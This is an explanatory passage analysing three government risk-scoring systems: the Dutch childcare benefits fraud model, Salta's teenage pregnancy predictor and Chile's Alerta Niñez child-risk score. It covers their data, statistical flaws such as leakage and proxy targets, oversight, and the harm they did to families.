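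The model scored claims using a few dozen indicators, including income and the distance between home and daycare. In principle, officials checked every claim that scored above 0.8, plus some of the highest-scoring claims below that. The tax office defended the use of income by pointing to a statistical link between income and wrongful applications, and said it wanted to spare poorer households large repayments, according to DutchNews' *Tax office singled out low income households for extra fraud checks*.

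Another indicator was whether the parent was a Dutch citizen. The model did not distinguish between foreign nationalities, and it counted dual nationals as Dutch. News reports often wrongly say that dual nationality raised a parent's score, perhaps because staff did look up second nationalities in group investigations. Citizenship is relevant to entitlement because a foreign parent must be living in the Netherlands lawfully. But the model had no indicator for lawful residence, so it treated foreign parents as a higher risk even when they were entitled to the benefit.

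The tax authority says it used the citizenship indicator from 2013. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens could confirm its use only from March 2016, because the tax authority had not documented the model's earlier training. The model stopped using the indicator in October 2018, after retraining showed that it no longer helped predict incorrect claims.

The model also learned to predict a proxy target, a recorded event that stands in for what the agency cares about. The office wanted to prevent both honest mistakes and abuse, but its training examples were marked only as correct or incorrect, so the model could not learn to tell a confused parent from a dishonest one.

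The official who received a high-scoring claim could not see which indicators had produced the score. The official therefore had to search the whole file for anything wrong, rather than check a specific detail such as an odd distance to the daycare, and under the strict reading almost any mistake counted. During the search, the office withheld the payment and usually asked the parent for documents. The University of Antwerp summary states that no official assessed these cases after selection, but the regulator's evidence contradicts this.

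Between 2014 and 2019, the model sent more than 90,000 claims to officials, about 25,000 of them for childcare. Officials lowered the benefit in over two-thirds of the 90,000 cases and raised it in almost 6,000. These figures may overstate the model's precision, because the officials who made the corrections knew that the model had singled out the claims. In 2023 the ministry was still planning to sample the files to find out why officials had made the corrections.

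### How errors spread between divisions

Engineers who investigate accidents often look for failures in how the parts of a system interact, since each part can seem to work properly by itself. In *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems* (2025), Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe used a method for finding such failures, systems-theoretic process analysis, to study the tax authority and identified three mechanisms.

The first problem was a lack of coordination. Several divisions could add and change fraud signals in the central database, each following its own procedures. A caseworker could not tell who had entered a signal, who had changed it or whether anyone had acted on it.

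A feedback loop made this worse. Risk models flagged any signal about a person on the monitoring list and sent it to a caseworker. Until 2019, the authority also used data from the list to train and test those models. Training on such data can exaggerate the risk of groups that officials check more often. In an invented example, two groups each submit 1,000 claims, and 100 in each group contain an error. Officials check half the claims from the first group and 5% from the second, so they find about 50 errors in the first and 5 in the second. If the training data count unchecked claims as correct, the model will rate the first group as ten times as risky, although both groups have the same error rate. Enbergs and colleagues do not measure how far the loop distorted real scores.

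The third mechanism was a misunderstanding about a checkbox labelled "1x1" in FSV entries. The benefits office used it to mark possible fraud that needed individual handling, but debt collectors believed a tick meant proven fraud and refused those people a personal payment plan. Enbergs and colleagues write that staff ticked the box by default, but PwC found it ticked for 45% of the people it studied, and in 57% of childcare entries. About 1,000 people with a tick were refused a payment plan or a voluntary debt settlement, though PwC could not prove that the tick was the reason in every case.

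### One family's claim

The invented family from earlier can show how these parts fit together. Each step happened to real parents, though not all of them went through every step.

The mother has Ghanaian citizenship and lives lawfully in the Netherlands. She reports that her child will attend daycare one more day a week. Her citizenship, low income and distance from the daycare push the score above 0.8, and the office withholds her payment. The official who opens the file cannot see the reasons for the score, but notices that she underpaid her own share by €200. Meanwhile, another employee enters her in FSV because of a tip about her daycare, ticks the 1x1 box and adds her to the monitoring list.

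The office finds the same shortfall in the previous year and reclaims both years' benefits, €28,000 in all. An official should now ask whether she acted deliberately or with gross negligence. According to Amnesty International, the office assumed this without asking if it had labelled someone a fraudster and they owed more than €3,000.

She asks for a personal payment plan. People on these plans paid what they could afford for 24 months, and the tax authority then stopped pursuing the rest. It could still deduct money from their benefits for three years. If she could afford €100 a month, she would pay €2,400 over the 24 months. A debt collector looks her up in FSV, sees the tick and refuses. The standard plan spreads the full debt over 24 months, at €1,167 a month. If she falls behind and the office blames her, the whole sum becomes due at once.

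The model only brought the file to the official. A neighbour's tip could have done the same, and the debt would still have been €28,000.

### A regulator with access to the system

In April 2017, the data protection authority received a tip that the benefits office was recording dual nationalities and using nationality to choose whom to check. The tax authority replied in July that it held no data on second nationalities and did not select on nationality. In April 2019, the director of the benefits office admitted that this reply had been incorrect or incomplete. "We were misled several times," Wolfsen said, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020).

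The Australian Ombudsman, who was also misled in 2017, relied largely on the departments' explanations. The Dutch regulator demanded documents in writing four times, visited the office twice, interviewed current and former staff and inspected the computer systems. It obtained eight scorecards, which proved that citizenship had been an indicator. Even so, it did not publish its findings until more than three years after the first tip.

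In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found that the benefits office had committed three violations. The office had kept second nationalities it did not need, used citizenship in the model, and used nationality to look for organised fraud. The regulator judged the last two discriminatory as well as unlawful. In November 2021 it fined the finance minister €2.75 million (*Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021). It imposed another fine in April 2022.

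When members of parliament asked for the model, the ministry answered that it could not turn the software into readable documents or hand it over electronically, according to a letter published by the Tweede Kamer (2021). In April 2022 the government corrected what it had told members four months earlier, because officials had in fact used the model's scores in group investigations (letter published by the Tweede Kamer, 2022).

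### Inquiries and compensation

A parliamentary committee called the treatment of parents an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned the next month. In February 2024, a second, broader inquiry blamed the government for acting illegally, and members of parliament and the press for creating hype about fraud, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). It also warned that the same thing could happen again unless officials changed how they regard people's constitutional rights.

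The government promised at least €30,000 to every parent wrongly accused of fraud, and more to those with larger losses. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward and 19,000 had been paid. The University of Antwerp reports that the government created a fund of €500 million, but paying €30,000 to each of the 42,000 parents would take €1.26 billion. Disputes between authorities, changing political demands and a complicated procedure slowed the payments. Redress is still under way in 2026, but the number of parents still waiting can't be worked out from the 2021 totals.

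Amnesty International also criticised the scheme because the fixed sum compensated parents for a false accusation of fraud but offered nothing specific for discrimination. If the model selected a foreign parent partly because of citizenship and officials then cleared them, that parent had suffered discrimination without being accused of fraud.

### How much harm would have remained without the model?

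Amnesty International argues that using citizenship in the score amounted to racial profiling, and that the model's secrecy left parents unable to defend themselves. It calls the model a "small but important" part of the scandal. OpenGlobalRights traces the root causes to a political climate in which poor people and immigrants were treated as suspects, and warns against concentrating on the software. The University of Antwerp gives more weight to the law, arguing that automation magnified an already flawed recovery process.

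According to the ministry's figures, the model sent about 25,000 childcare claims to officials in six years. It selected new claims and changes so that officials could catch errors before the office paid. The ruinous debts came from reclaiming money that families had already spent, so the model's selections may not account for many of the 35,000 affected parents. Some checks probably led officials to look back at earlier years, but nobody has published a count. According to the Tweede Kamer letter of 2023, only a small percentage of the selected claims belonged to people with an FSV entry or a finding of intent or gross negligence, and the ministry does not know whether the model led to either.

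The scores also played a limited part in the group investigations. PwC found three cases in which the scores helped trigger an investigation, though the number of parents involved is unclear. In another case that cited the scores, the office investigated 41 people and stopped at least one benefit for 15 of them. Two further investigations, which used the scores as one of several criteria, covered 130 people.

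Without the model, officials would have spent the same hours checking other claims under the same all-or-nothing rule. They might have found fewer errors, and foreign and low-income parents would have been less burdened. Most of the large debts would probably have remained, because they depended on that rule, the group investigations and the refusal of payment plans. The model itself mainly caused delayed payments and unequal scrutiny, which were serious for families who needed the money to keep a child in daycare.

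PwC similarly concluded that the blacklist, FSV, was one source of the problems, but that the root cause was the way the office handled suspicions. Its researchers found dozens of different ways of handling them where there should have been a single procedure.

The same tax authority had better results with a risk model for checking VAT refunds. *Tax and Customs Administration books good results using risk models* (Netherlands Court of Audit, June 2019) reported that this fairly simple model had raised the share of checked returns in which inspectors found errors from 17% to 34%. It also brought in about €60 million a year. A model for income tax did less well because it could not indicate where in a return the error might be, so inspectors had to check the whole return by hand. Officials checking childcare claims had the same problem, and any mistake they found had much harsher consequences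 for the parents.

The auditors saw no sign of unethical profiling in the two models they examined. The audit did not cover the childcare model, which was still running and had used citizenship until eight months earlier.

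## Could Salta's system predict teenage pregnancy?

The Dutch tax authority could count how many of the claims its model selected needed correcting. Nobody has published such a count for the system that Salta, a province in north-western Argentina, used to predict teenage pregnancy. The public had only a governor's remarks, a technical note by a Microsoft employee, and several inconsistent accuracy figures.

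Teenage pregnancy was a real problem in Salta. Mothers under 19 accounted for 4,914 births in 2017, more than 18% of the province's total, as Pedace, Schleider and Balmaceda report in *Inteligencia artificial y sesgos* (2023). The provincial Ministry of Early Childhood deployed the Plataforma Tecnológica de Intervención Social ("Technology Platform for Social Intervention"), which was supposed to predict both teenage pregnancy and school dropout. Microsoft supplied the basic technology. Other partners were UNICEF, the housing charity Techo and Fundación CONIN, which works on child malnutrition. CONIN's founder, the paediatrician Abel Albino, publicly opposes abortion, contraception and sex education in schools. In *Predictive puericulture in Argentina* (2023), a history of the platform, Hagerty, Aranda and Jemio could not establish how far Albino was personally involved.

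The ministry and Microsoft presented the platform in Buenos Aires on 20 March 2018. The governor, Juan Manuel Urtubey, told the audience that the province had identified almost 500 girls it needed to go and find. On 11 April he said on television that the technology could predict five or six years ahead, with name and address, which girl was "86 per cent predestined to have a teenage pregnancy". Congress began hearings that week on legalising abortion, which Urtubey opposed. Journalists quickly started asking how the system worked.

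### What the ministry collected

The ministry's "territorial agents" visited homes in low-income districts of the city of Salta in 2016 and 2017, interviewed residents and recorded GPS positions. Pedace and colleagues put the total at just under 300,000 people, including 12,692 girls and young women aged 10 to 19. The Microsoft developer, Facundo Davancens, described a smaller dataset of more than 200,000 residents, according to El Cronista's *Sirven los algoritmos para tomar decisiones sobre políticas públicas*.

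For minors, the agents asked the head of the household for consent. Refusing may have been difficult. Ana Pérez Declercq, who directs an observatory on violence against women, pointed out in WIRED's *The Case of the Creepy Algorithm That ‘Predicted’ Teen Pregnancy* (2022) that families relied on the same ministry for vaccinations and free milk.

The records included each girl's age, ethnicity, country of origin, disability status and neighbourhood. They also covered the size of her household, whether its head had dropped out of school, whether the bathroom had hot water, and whether she was or had been pregnant. They contained nothing on contraception or sex education, as Zuazo noted in *Algorithms and inequalities* (2018), or on abortion or sexual violence. The ministry collected no such data on boys or men. In GISWatch's *Decolonising AI* (2019), Paz Peña and Joana Varon argued that this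 put the blame for unwanted pregnancies on girls.

A model can predict an event from data that doesn't include its causes. Hot water might be a useful indicator simply because the poorest homes lack it. But a ministry that wants to prevent pregnancies needs to know what it can change, and data on hot water doesn't show whether a girl lacks contraception or needs protection from a man in her home. According to UNFPA Argentina's *El pediatra me dijo que estaba embarazada* (2026), a 2024 study of Salta girls who became pregnant at 15 or younger looked at these missing subjects, covering the relationships in which the pregnancies occurred, the girls' experiences with schools and health services, and how they used information about contraception.

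### A test on girls the model had already seen

The developers claimed that the model's predictions were correct 98.2% of the time. Davancens had posted a description of the method on the code-sharing site GitHub in November 2017, and the Applied Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires (LIAA) studied it after the governor's television appearance. LIAA's critique, *About the automatic prediction of teenage pregnancies* (2019), which El Cronista was already quoting in May 2018, identified three problems.

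The first problem was data leakage, in which a model trains on information it would not have in real use, making its test results look too good. Developers normally train a model on some records and test it on others. Pregnant girls were the minority in Salta's data, and a model trained on so few examples may learn little about them. Davancens therefore used SMOTE, a standard technique that generates artificial records closely resembling the real ones in the smaller group. This is legitimate if the developer applies it only to the training records. Davancens generated the artificial records first and then divided all the records at random, so the test data contained near-copies of records the model had trained on.

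LIAA illustrates the effect with a system whose only input is each girl's first and last name. Such a system could not make useful predictions about girls outside the survey, but it could still pass this test. In an invented example, a survey covers 1,000 girls with different names, of whom 50 have been pregnant. The developer makes 18 near-copies of each of the 50 and uses half the records for testing. The model labels a girl "pregnant" only when her name closely matches that of a pregnant girl in its training data.

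| | Copy first, then split | Split first, then copy |
|---|---|---|
| Training half | About 475 "pregnant" records, 475 others | 25 pregnant girls and 450 copies, 475 others |
| Test half | About 475 "pregnant" records, 475 others | 25 pregnant girls, 475 others |
| "Pregnant" test records the model recognises | Nearly all | None |
| Accuracy | Nearly 100% | 95% |

In the first column, each pregnant girl has 19 almost identical records. The chance that a test record has no match in the training half is about one in 260,000. The model therefore scores almost perfectly by memorizing individual girls, and it would miss every pregnant girl in another town.

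Salta's model did not use names, but a girl's age, neighbourhood, ethnicity, household size and whether her home has hot water can together identify her almost as well. LIAA concluded that nobody could know the system's true accuracy. Someone else had independently reported a similar error on the GitHub page. Luciana Ferrer, who helped write the critique, told El Cronista that if the province had really used the method in the document, the work was badly done, and that this was not a matter of opinion.

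Salta's developers claimed near-perfect results from a household survey, which should have aroused suspicion even without the document. In a mass prediction study described by The Living Library, researchers applied machine learning to a vast dataset that social scientists had built over 15 years, and none predicted people's life outcomes very accurately.

### Rare events make high accuracy easy

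The model in the second column of the table is 95% accurate although it finds none of the 25 pregnant girls. An agency that flags nobody can also be highly accurate when an event is rare. If 228 of the 12,692 girls in Salta's survey had been pregnant, a program that answered "no" for every girl would have been 98.2% accurate. The developers probably did not reach their figure this way, because the artificial records raised the share of pregnancies in the test, but nobody could tell from that figure alone whether the system found any pregnant girls.

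The other published figures add to the confusion. Pablo Abeleira, the ministry's technology coordinator, said the model had a "level of precision" of almost 90% in a pilot. It is unclear whether he meant precision in the statistical sense or overall accuracy. Eticas Foundation, citing a 2018 report by the World Wide Web Foundation, gives a false positive rate of 15%. A system that wrongly flagged 15% of the girls who were not pregnant could be 98.2% accurate only if at least 88% of the girls in the test were pregnant. The 15% and 98.2% figures must therefore come from different tests or versions of the model, unless one of them is wrong.

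The governor's 86% is the hardest figure to interpret. He presented it as one girl's chance of becoming pregnant, which differs from a model's overall accuracy and from the share of pregnancies it catches. Suppose 5% of the 12,692 girls will become pregnant, and the system catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 15% of the rest. It would flag about 570 girls correctly and 1,800 wrongly. A flagged girl would then have a 24% chance of becoming pregnant, and most of the officials' visits would be to girls who would not.

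### Records of the present cannot test a forecast

LIAA's second objection was that pregnancy records are unreliable. Families often hide a teenage pregnancy, and some pregnancies end in clandestine abortions, which the laboratory considered common enough to distort the data. The system's data therefore recorded only pregnancies that households were willing to disclose to a government visitor. A model trained on these answers would partly predict which families talk openly to officials.

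The third problem would have remained even with perfect records and a correct test. The survey asked whether a girl was or had been pregnant, and recorded her living conditions at the same visit. At best, a model could use such data to identify girls who had already been pregnant. Forecasting requires information from five or six years before the pregnancy, when a girl's circumstances may have been very different.

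For example, a 17-year-old might live with her baby and her boyfriend's parents. The model could associate crowded homes with teenage pregnancy, although in her case the crowding came afterwards. Age is a worse problem because hardly any 11-year-olds have been pregnant. A model trained on this survey would therefore tend to give 11-year-olds low scores, including those who will be pregnant at 16, whom a long-range forecast is supposed to find.

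To test a five-year forecast, the ministry would have had to score girls from the 2016 and 2017 surveys, wait until 2021 or 2022, and see which had become pregnant. Those results could not have existed when the governor spoke.

### The ministry's answers

When the World Wide Web Foundation asked the ministry about LIAA's criticisms, officials said that the current model, unlike the one on GitHub, used independent datasets for training and testing, according to a summary by Pedace and colleagues. If so, that would fix the leakage, but it would also mean that the published accuracy figure belonged to an older model. The ministry released no test results for the new one.

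Officials responded to the criticism about forecasting by saying that they regularly updated and retrained the model. Retraining helps only if the new data show what later happened to girls surveyed years earlier, and the programme was too new to have such data. They responded to the criticism about bias by saying that the model was only for vulnerable populations, since those were the ministry's responsibility. That partly answers the worry about comparing rich and poor families, because the surveys covered only poor districts, but it doesn't address pregnancies that families in those districts concealed.

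The GitHub document later disappeared, though the Internet Archive kept a copy. Pedace and colleagues could not establish whether the criticism prompted its removal. Microsoft had promoted the platform as an innovation unique in Argentina, but there is no reply from the company to the laboratory's findings in the published accounts.

### What would happen to a girl on the list?

The system sent its list to the ministry, which was supposed to deal with each case. In an interview, the official in charge described the response as "family strengthening" and a "human approach". When asked whether this included sex education and contraceptives, he answered only that his team gave the results to the relevant departments.

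This vagueness matters because the same list could lead to very different treatment. A nurse might offer a girl confidential advice, or an official might tell her parents that a computer had predicted she would become pregnant. A 2016 ministry video about a related system, built by Microsoft and CONIN, described sharing data with priests, police, teachers and tribal leaders. Hagerty and colleagues could not determine whether the pregnancy system worked the same way. They also see the platform as a continuation of the Argentine state's long history of monitoring poor mothers, an objection that would apply even if its forecasts were accurate.

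Even an accurate list might have added little. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2025), Perdomo, Britton and colleagues studied a dropout warning system that ranked students accurately by risk. They found the state could target help just as effectively using information about students' surroundings, without individual scores. If the same is true of teenage pregnancy, Salta could have offered sex education and contraception to every girl in the surveyed districts without naming anyone. A national law had required comprehensive sex education since 2007, but Salta did not provide it until 2018.

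Nobody has shown that the platform changed any service or prevented a pregnancy. The World Wide Web Foundation urged the ministry to publish a technical report, document the system's impact and explain how the model related to the causes of teenage pregnancy. According to Hagerty and colleagues, the ministry did none of this. WIRED reported in 2022 that nobody had formally reviewed the platform or assessed its effects on girls and women.

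Other governments took an interest despite the doubts. GISWatch reported in 2019 that the provinces of La Rioja, Tierra del Fuego and Chaco, and La Guajira in Colombia, were deploying the system, but Eticas Foundation describes these governments as still negotiating. Coding Rights' *Not My A.I* (2021) says Microsoft also worked with a government in Brazil. In Salta, the public promises stopped after a change of government in 2019, but WIRED could not establish whether the ministry had ever suspended the system.

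### Testing a vendor's figure before repeating it

The document containing the error had been public for five months when the governor went on television. The laboratory found the mistake without access to the data or the software, so the ministry could have asked a university statistician to check the same document. Instead, Microsoft, the vendor, quoted the ministry's claim of almost 90% in its announcement, using its customer's claim as evidence that the product worked.

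An agency can also test a vendor's claim without understanding the model. Before giving Microsoft the survey, the ministry could have set aside the records of 2,000 girls chosen at random. Later it could have sent Microsoft those records without the answers about pregnancy, asked for predictions, and compared them with the girls' answers in a spreadsheet. Because the developers would not have had these records during training, near-copies of them could not have inflated the result. The ministry would have seen how many pregnant girls the model missed and how many others it wrongly flagged.

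This check would have caught the leakage but not the confusion between present and future, because the answers the ministry held back for testing would also have described the present. To find that problem, someone at the ministry would have had to ask how a survey from 2016 and 2017 could support a claim about what would happen five or six years later.

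## What did Chile's child-risk score measure, and who could check it?

The developers of Chile's Alerta Niñez avoided the mistakes that made Salta's accuracy figures worthless. They used records up to June 2016 to predict what would happen to children over the next two years, and tested the predictions on the third of the children whose records they had kept out of training. The model did well on the usual measures. But it predicted only a narrow substitute for what the government wanted to prevent, and outsiders could not find out how well it worked once local offices began using it.

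### A score before there were offices to use it

More than a thousand children died in privately run Chilean care homes between 2005 and 2016, according to CHRGJ. Sebastián Piñera promised an alert system in his programme for government and announced it on 11 March 2018, his first day as president. The state would use it to find children when they dropped out of school, took drugs or committed a first crime, and help their families before a court had to step in.

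Valderrama used tender documents and transparency requests to reconstruct what followed. In May 2018, the Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez in Santiago invited Rhema Vaithianathan, co-director of the Auckland research centre, to speak about predictive models and meet staff from the Ministry of Social Development, the deploying agency. Her team had built the model that a New Zealand minister blocked and a screening tool for Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. On 6 September, the ministry published a tender for a "targeting instrument". A week later, Vaithianathan spoke at a second seminar, organised by the Chilean university and the ministry. In October, the ministry awarded the contract, worth 159 million pesos (about US$231,000), to the only bidder, a joint venture between the Chilean university and the commercial arm of Vaithianathan's university.

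Valderrama thinks the tender was tailored to this bidder. Experience carried 60% of the marks, which favoured the few teams that had built such models before. That is defensible for work this sensitive, but ethics, transparency and fairness carried no marks. The ministry left the winner to identify the ethical issues. The developers did so, and recommended that the ministry evaluate the pilot's effects, publish evidence that the tool worked and let families opt out, but the ministry was not bound by their advice. Their consultation was limited to five interviews in Chile and conversations with three foreign experts, two of whom worked at Vaithianathan's own centre.

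The offices came last. The commune of La Florida signed the first agreement to open one in March 2019, three months before the developers delivered their final report. Twelve communes took part in the pilot that year.

### What the model knew about a child

The developers had anonymous records of 3.9 million children who were 15 or younger on 30 June 2016. They described each child with 280 variables.

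| Source | What it covered | Variables |
|---|---|---|
| SENAME, the national children's service | Earlier programmes for the child or family | 75 |
| Education ministry | Enrolment, results, the family's schooling | 57 |
| Chile Crece Contigo, an early-childhood programme | Risks in pregnancy and infancy | 39 |
| Census | Social vulnerability near the home | 37 |
| Social Registry of Households | The family's economic situation | 32 |
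| Crime prevention office | Crime near the home | 24 |
| Civil registry | Age, family composition | 16 |

The model's developers coded every variable as 1 or 0 and replaced missing values with 0. A zero for a risk in pregnancy could therefore mean that a clinic had found no such risk, or that there was no record of the pregnancy. Extra columns marked children who were missing from a whole source, which helped the model distinguish the two cases. But about 80% of the children did not appear in Chile Crece Contigo's risk records, and about two-thirds had no census or crime data for their neighbourhood.

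The developers had expected location to be highly predictive. Critics feared that location variables, such as counts of burglaries or single-parent homes, could raise the score of every child in a poor district. Because so much of this data was missing, the prototype could do this only for a minority of children, but a later version with fuller data could do it for many more.

Mothers also appear in these records far more than fathers do, because antenatal clinics collect information about the mother. The model therefore has less data on dangers that come from the father.

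### How LASSO turns records into a score

Logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no events, gives each variable a weight. To score a child, the software adds up the weights of the variables marked 1 and converts the sum into a probability. Fitting the model means finding the weights that produce probabilities closest to what happened to the children in the training data.

With 280 variables, some will seem useful by coincidence. LASSO (least absolute shrinkage and selection operator) discourages this by putting a price on weights. It looks for the weights that minimise:

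*prediction error + λ × (sum of the sizes of all the weights)*

The number λ sets the size of the penalty on the weights. If a variable reduces the error by less than the penalty its weight would add, LASSO sets that weight to exactly zero, which removes the variable from the model. If two variables carry nearly the same information, such as low household income and free school meals, LASSO may keep one and discard the other. The remaining variables are therefore useful for prediction, but they are not a list of causes.

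The developers compared LASSO with four other methods. Random forest had a perfect AUC of 1.000 on the training children but 0.913 on the test children, which suggests it had partly memorised the training data. LASSO scored 0.948 in training and 0.942 in testing, and none of the more complex methods beat it when tested on children of all ages. The developers chose LASSO for its simplicity. That simplicity also helps oversight, because a ministry can print a LASSO model as a table of variables and weights that any statistician can read.

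One form of data leakage may have remained. The developers used 2018 copies of records that were supposed to show what officials knew in June 2016. If someone had added to a child's file after a removal, the model could have learned from the later entry. The developers wrote that this problem would have to be identified once the model ran on live data. They also could not test the model on 16- and 17-year-olds, who would turn 18 and leave SENAME's responsibility before the two years ended. They assumed that this group had similar risk factors to 14- and 15-year-olds and recommended using the same model.

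### Removal as a stand-in for harm

Alerta Niñez was meant to prevent violations of children's rights, which the government defined to include abuse, neglect, child labour, drug use, teenage pregnancy and dropping out of school. No database records all of these, so the developers needed a proxy to predict. They tried several kinds of contact with SENAME, from taking part in any of its programmes to removal from the family. Removal gave the best results, so they focused most of their analysis on it.

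Ease of prediction is a poor reason to choose an event as a model's target. Support for a pupil about to leave school may do nothing to prevent the child's removal from home, and a family can badly need help without being at risk of losing a child. The main version of the target also counted teenagers in juvenile detention along with children a court had placed in a care home or foster family. A high score could therefore mean that a child was in danger at home or that the child was likely to be locked up for an offence. The developers tested a version without the detained teenagers, but Valderrama could not establish which target the ministry finally used.

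Removal also depends on someone noticing the harm and reporting it, and on a court agreeing. Families who use public clinics and apply for benefits deal with officials who might report them, and they leave more records for the model to use. The developers found that the model caught a larger share of removals among poorer children than among richer ones. They could not measure the gap well because the household's economic classification was missing for half of the children under 4 and for more than a quarter of all children.

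Even with complete data, this test would understate the problem, because it can find removals the model failed to predict but not abused children the courts missed. For example, two children might suffer the same abuse, one in a poor family and one in a wealthy family that uses private doctors. If a court removes only the first, the second child's low score counts as a correct prediction.

The developers recommended telling frontline staff that the model performed less well for richer families. They were less concerned about ethnicity, and CHRGJ quotes their final report as saying that in Chile "we frankly don't see similar concerns about race". CHRGJ objects that indigenous groups have the country's highest poverty rates, and expects the score to flag their children disproportionately. It bases this prediction on the choice of variables, and the ministry could have tested it by comparing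 flag rates for indigenous and other children.

The developers checked the score against deaths from all causes to see whether it reflected danger as well as contact with officials. A random 5% of children would account for about 5% of deaths. The all-ages model's top 5% accounted for 25% of deaths among 14- and 15-year-olds, but only 12% among children under 4 and 5% among those aged 4 and 5. The test is imprecise because it includes deaths from illness and accidents, but it gives little support to the idea that a model trained on removals also identifies young children whose lives are at risk.

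### Children the offices did not serve

The developers reported results with and without the 75 variables on earlier contact with SENAME. These are the figures for the single model covering all ages, counting the highest-scoring 5% of children as flagged.

| | Ages 0–3 | 4–5 | 6–13 | 14–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC with SENAME history | 0.942 | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.922 |
| AUC without it | 0.888 | 0.879 | 0.892 | 0.882 |
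| True positive rate with SENAME history | 69% | 69% | 74% | 78% |
| True positive rate without it | 40% | 46% | 52% | 63% |

Dropping these variables lowers the AUC only slightly, but the share of removals the model identifies among the youngest children falls from about two-thirds to two-fifths. The AUC barely reflects this drop because it averages over all pairs of children, and most pairs include a child whose score is far from the cut-off.

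The loss matters because the pilot offices worked on prevention, while other programmes looked after children whose rights had already been violated. The software marked a child as "does not apply" if the records showed a current violation, a court case or a place in SENAME's network. These are the children whose own SENAME history would have been most useful to the model. The rates of 69% to 78% therefore include many children who could never have appeared on an office's list.

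The lower figures are probably a better guide, but they are still inconclusive. The excluded children were still in the test data after the variables were removed. Some of the 75 variables also describe relatives, so they could help to rank a girl who has never been in a SENAME programme but whose brother has. Recalculating the results without the excluded children would resolve this, but Valderrama's account of the final report includes no such test.

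### How many flags would be right?

The developers published neither the model's precision nor its false positive rate. Precision can be worked out from three numbers:

*precision = true positive rate × base rate ÷ share of children flagged*

The test data covered 1,309,464 children, so the top 5% is 65,473. The single model with SENAME history had a true positive rate of roughly 70%. Valderrama's account omits the base rate, so the table below assumes that courts removed 1% of the children within two years.

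| | Later removed | Not removed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,166 | 56,307 | 65,473 |
| Not flagged | 3,929 | 1,240,062 | 1,243,991 |
| Total | 13,095 | 1,296,369 | 1,309,464 |

Precision is 14%, so six out of seven flagged children would not have been removed from their families. The false positive rate is only about 4% because the 56,307 wrong flags are divided by the 1.3 million children who stayed with their families. Precision would be 7% if the true base rate were 0.5%, and 28% if it were 2%.

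The exclusions could lower precision further. As an invented example, suppose 20,000 of the flagged children were already in the protection system, and courts later removed 6,000 of them. Of the 45,473 children left on the lists, 3,166 would be removed, or 7%. Children with a SENAME history are probably over-represented among the correct flags, so precision is likely to be lower for the children the offices could serve than for all flagged children.

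Still, a precision of 14% is 14 times what an office would achieve by visiting families at random. The offices also worked down from the top of the list, where precision should be higher than in the top 5% as a whole. By August 2020 they were serving 3,354 children.

### From the list to the family's door

Each office had a coordinator, case managers with at least 40 cases each, and family therapists. The coordinator received a list of children ranked by score and assigned families to the case managers. A case manager tried three times within ten working days to reach the family and invite it to take part. If the family refused or could not be found, the coordinator moved on to another family.

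If a family accepted, the case manager visited their home and assessed them on a standard scale covering areas such as safety, parenting and health. The manager could add new concerns or dismiss the ones that had put the child on the list. The family then agreed to a care plan lasting up to four months. At the end, the manager repeated the assessment and followed the family for up to six more months.

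This procedure is the best argument for the system. It could bring help before a court had to consider removal, and a family flagged by mistake could decline the invitation. Nobody lost a benefit or acquired a debt because of a score. People made the final choice, and the ministry described the score as one input among several. Teachers, health workers and other local professionals could also raise alerts, as could Chile Crece Contigo. But in November 2020 the predictive model was the largest source of cases, accounting for 56.8% of the children receiving help, compared with 32% for Chile Crece Contigo and 11.2% for local professionals.

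Accepting help was voluntary, but being scored was not, because the software had processed the child's records before anyone contacted the family. The later consent form authorised the use of data for "targeting" without mentioning a prediction or a score. The developers had acknowledged that running an algorithm might need separate consent, but thought this less relevant in Chile because people there had long accepted the state's use of their data to classify households for benefits. Valderrama points out that the model also used records of families who had never joined the household registry. Agreeing to an income classification is also different from agreeing to a forecast about one's child.

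An uninvited visit can also do harm, because parents may feel accused or blame each other when an official tells them their child is at risk. Valderrama found no procedure for addressing this harm when a family declined help and the case manager closed the file.

### What the ministry would not disclose

The ministry released the developers' final report and workshop slides under the transparency law. Key officials refused to be interviewed, and the ministry did not disclose how the model performed in use. It also refused to break down the flagged children by sex, age, economic level, migrant status or disability, because this might identify individuals. National totals by sex or age group would be unlikely to identify anyone, though the concern is reasonable for a small commune.

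When Valderrama asked what share of children's scores had risen, fallen or stayed the same over six months, the undersecretariat replied that it had no such calculation. He also could not find out whether the live model used SENAME history or whether the cut-off was 5% or 10%. Staff told him that the model still used LASSO, as the developers had designed it, and that improving it was not a priority because of the budget. The ministry's software maintenance contracts required a scan for security weaknesses and specified a project manager and two programmers, but no statistician who could check the predictions.

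Officials justified their caution by saying the system was a pilot and not yet consolidated. The Ministerio de Desarrollo Social y Familia's *Informe de detalle de Programas Sociales*, prepared for the 2021 budget, lists the pilot's end date as "permanent". The wider public sector was not much more open. According to Radio Nuevo Mundo, the transparency council had to send information requests to 18 institutions for its 2026 review.

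Three outside evaluations were planned or under way by 2020. In one, the World Bank was to report on how the pilot offices were set up and run. In another, the United Nations Development Programme agreed to measure the offices' effect on families, especially through family therapy. These two could show whether the help worked, but not whether the score found the right children, because a good therapy programme can have good results even with a poorly chosen list of children.

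The third evaluation concerned the score itself. Officials told Valderrama that the Spanish firm Eticas would audit the ranking for bias, with money from the Inter-American Development Bank. When his study came out in March 2021, he had found neither the audit's criteria nor its results, and it is unclear whether the ministry or the bank has released them since. Such an audit can be made public, as the bank showed by publishing Eticas' *Robô Laura*, an audit of software that detects when patients are deteriorating. That audit analyzes the scoring and how well the predicted risks match reality.

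Without an auditor, the ministry could have compared how often case managers found serious problems in families from the model's list and in families referred by local professionals, because its platform recorded the managers' first assessment of each family. This would have measured need more directly than removal does, although managers who know that a family has a high score may look harder for problems, as Dutch officials may have done.

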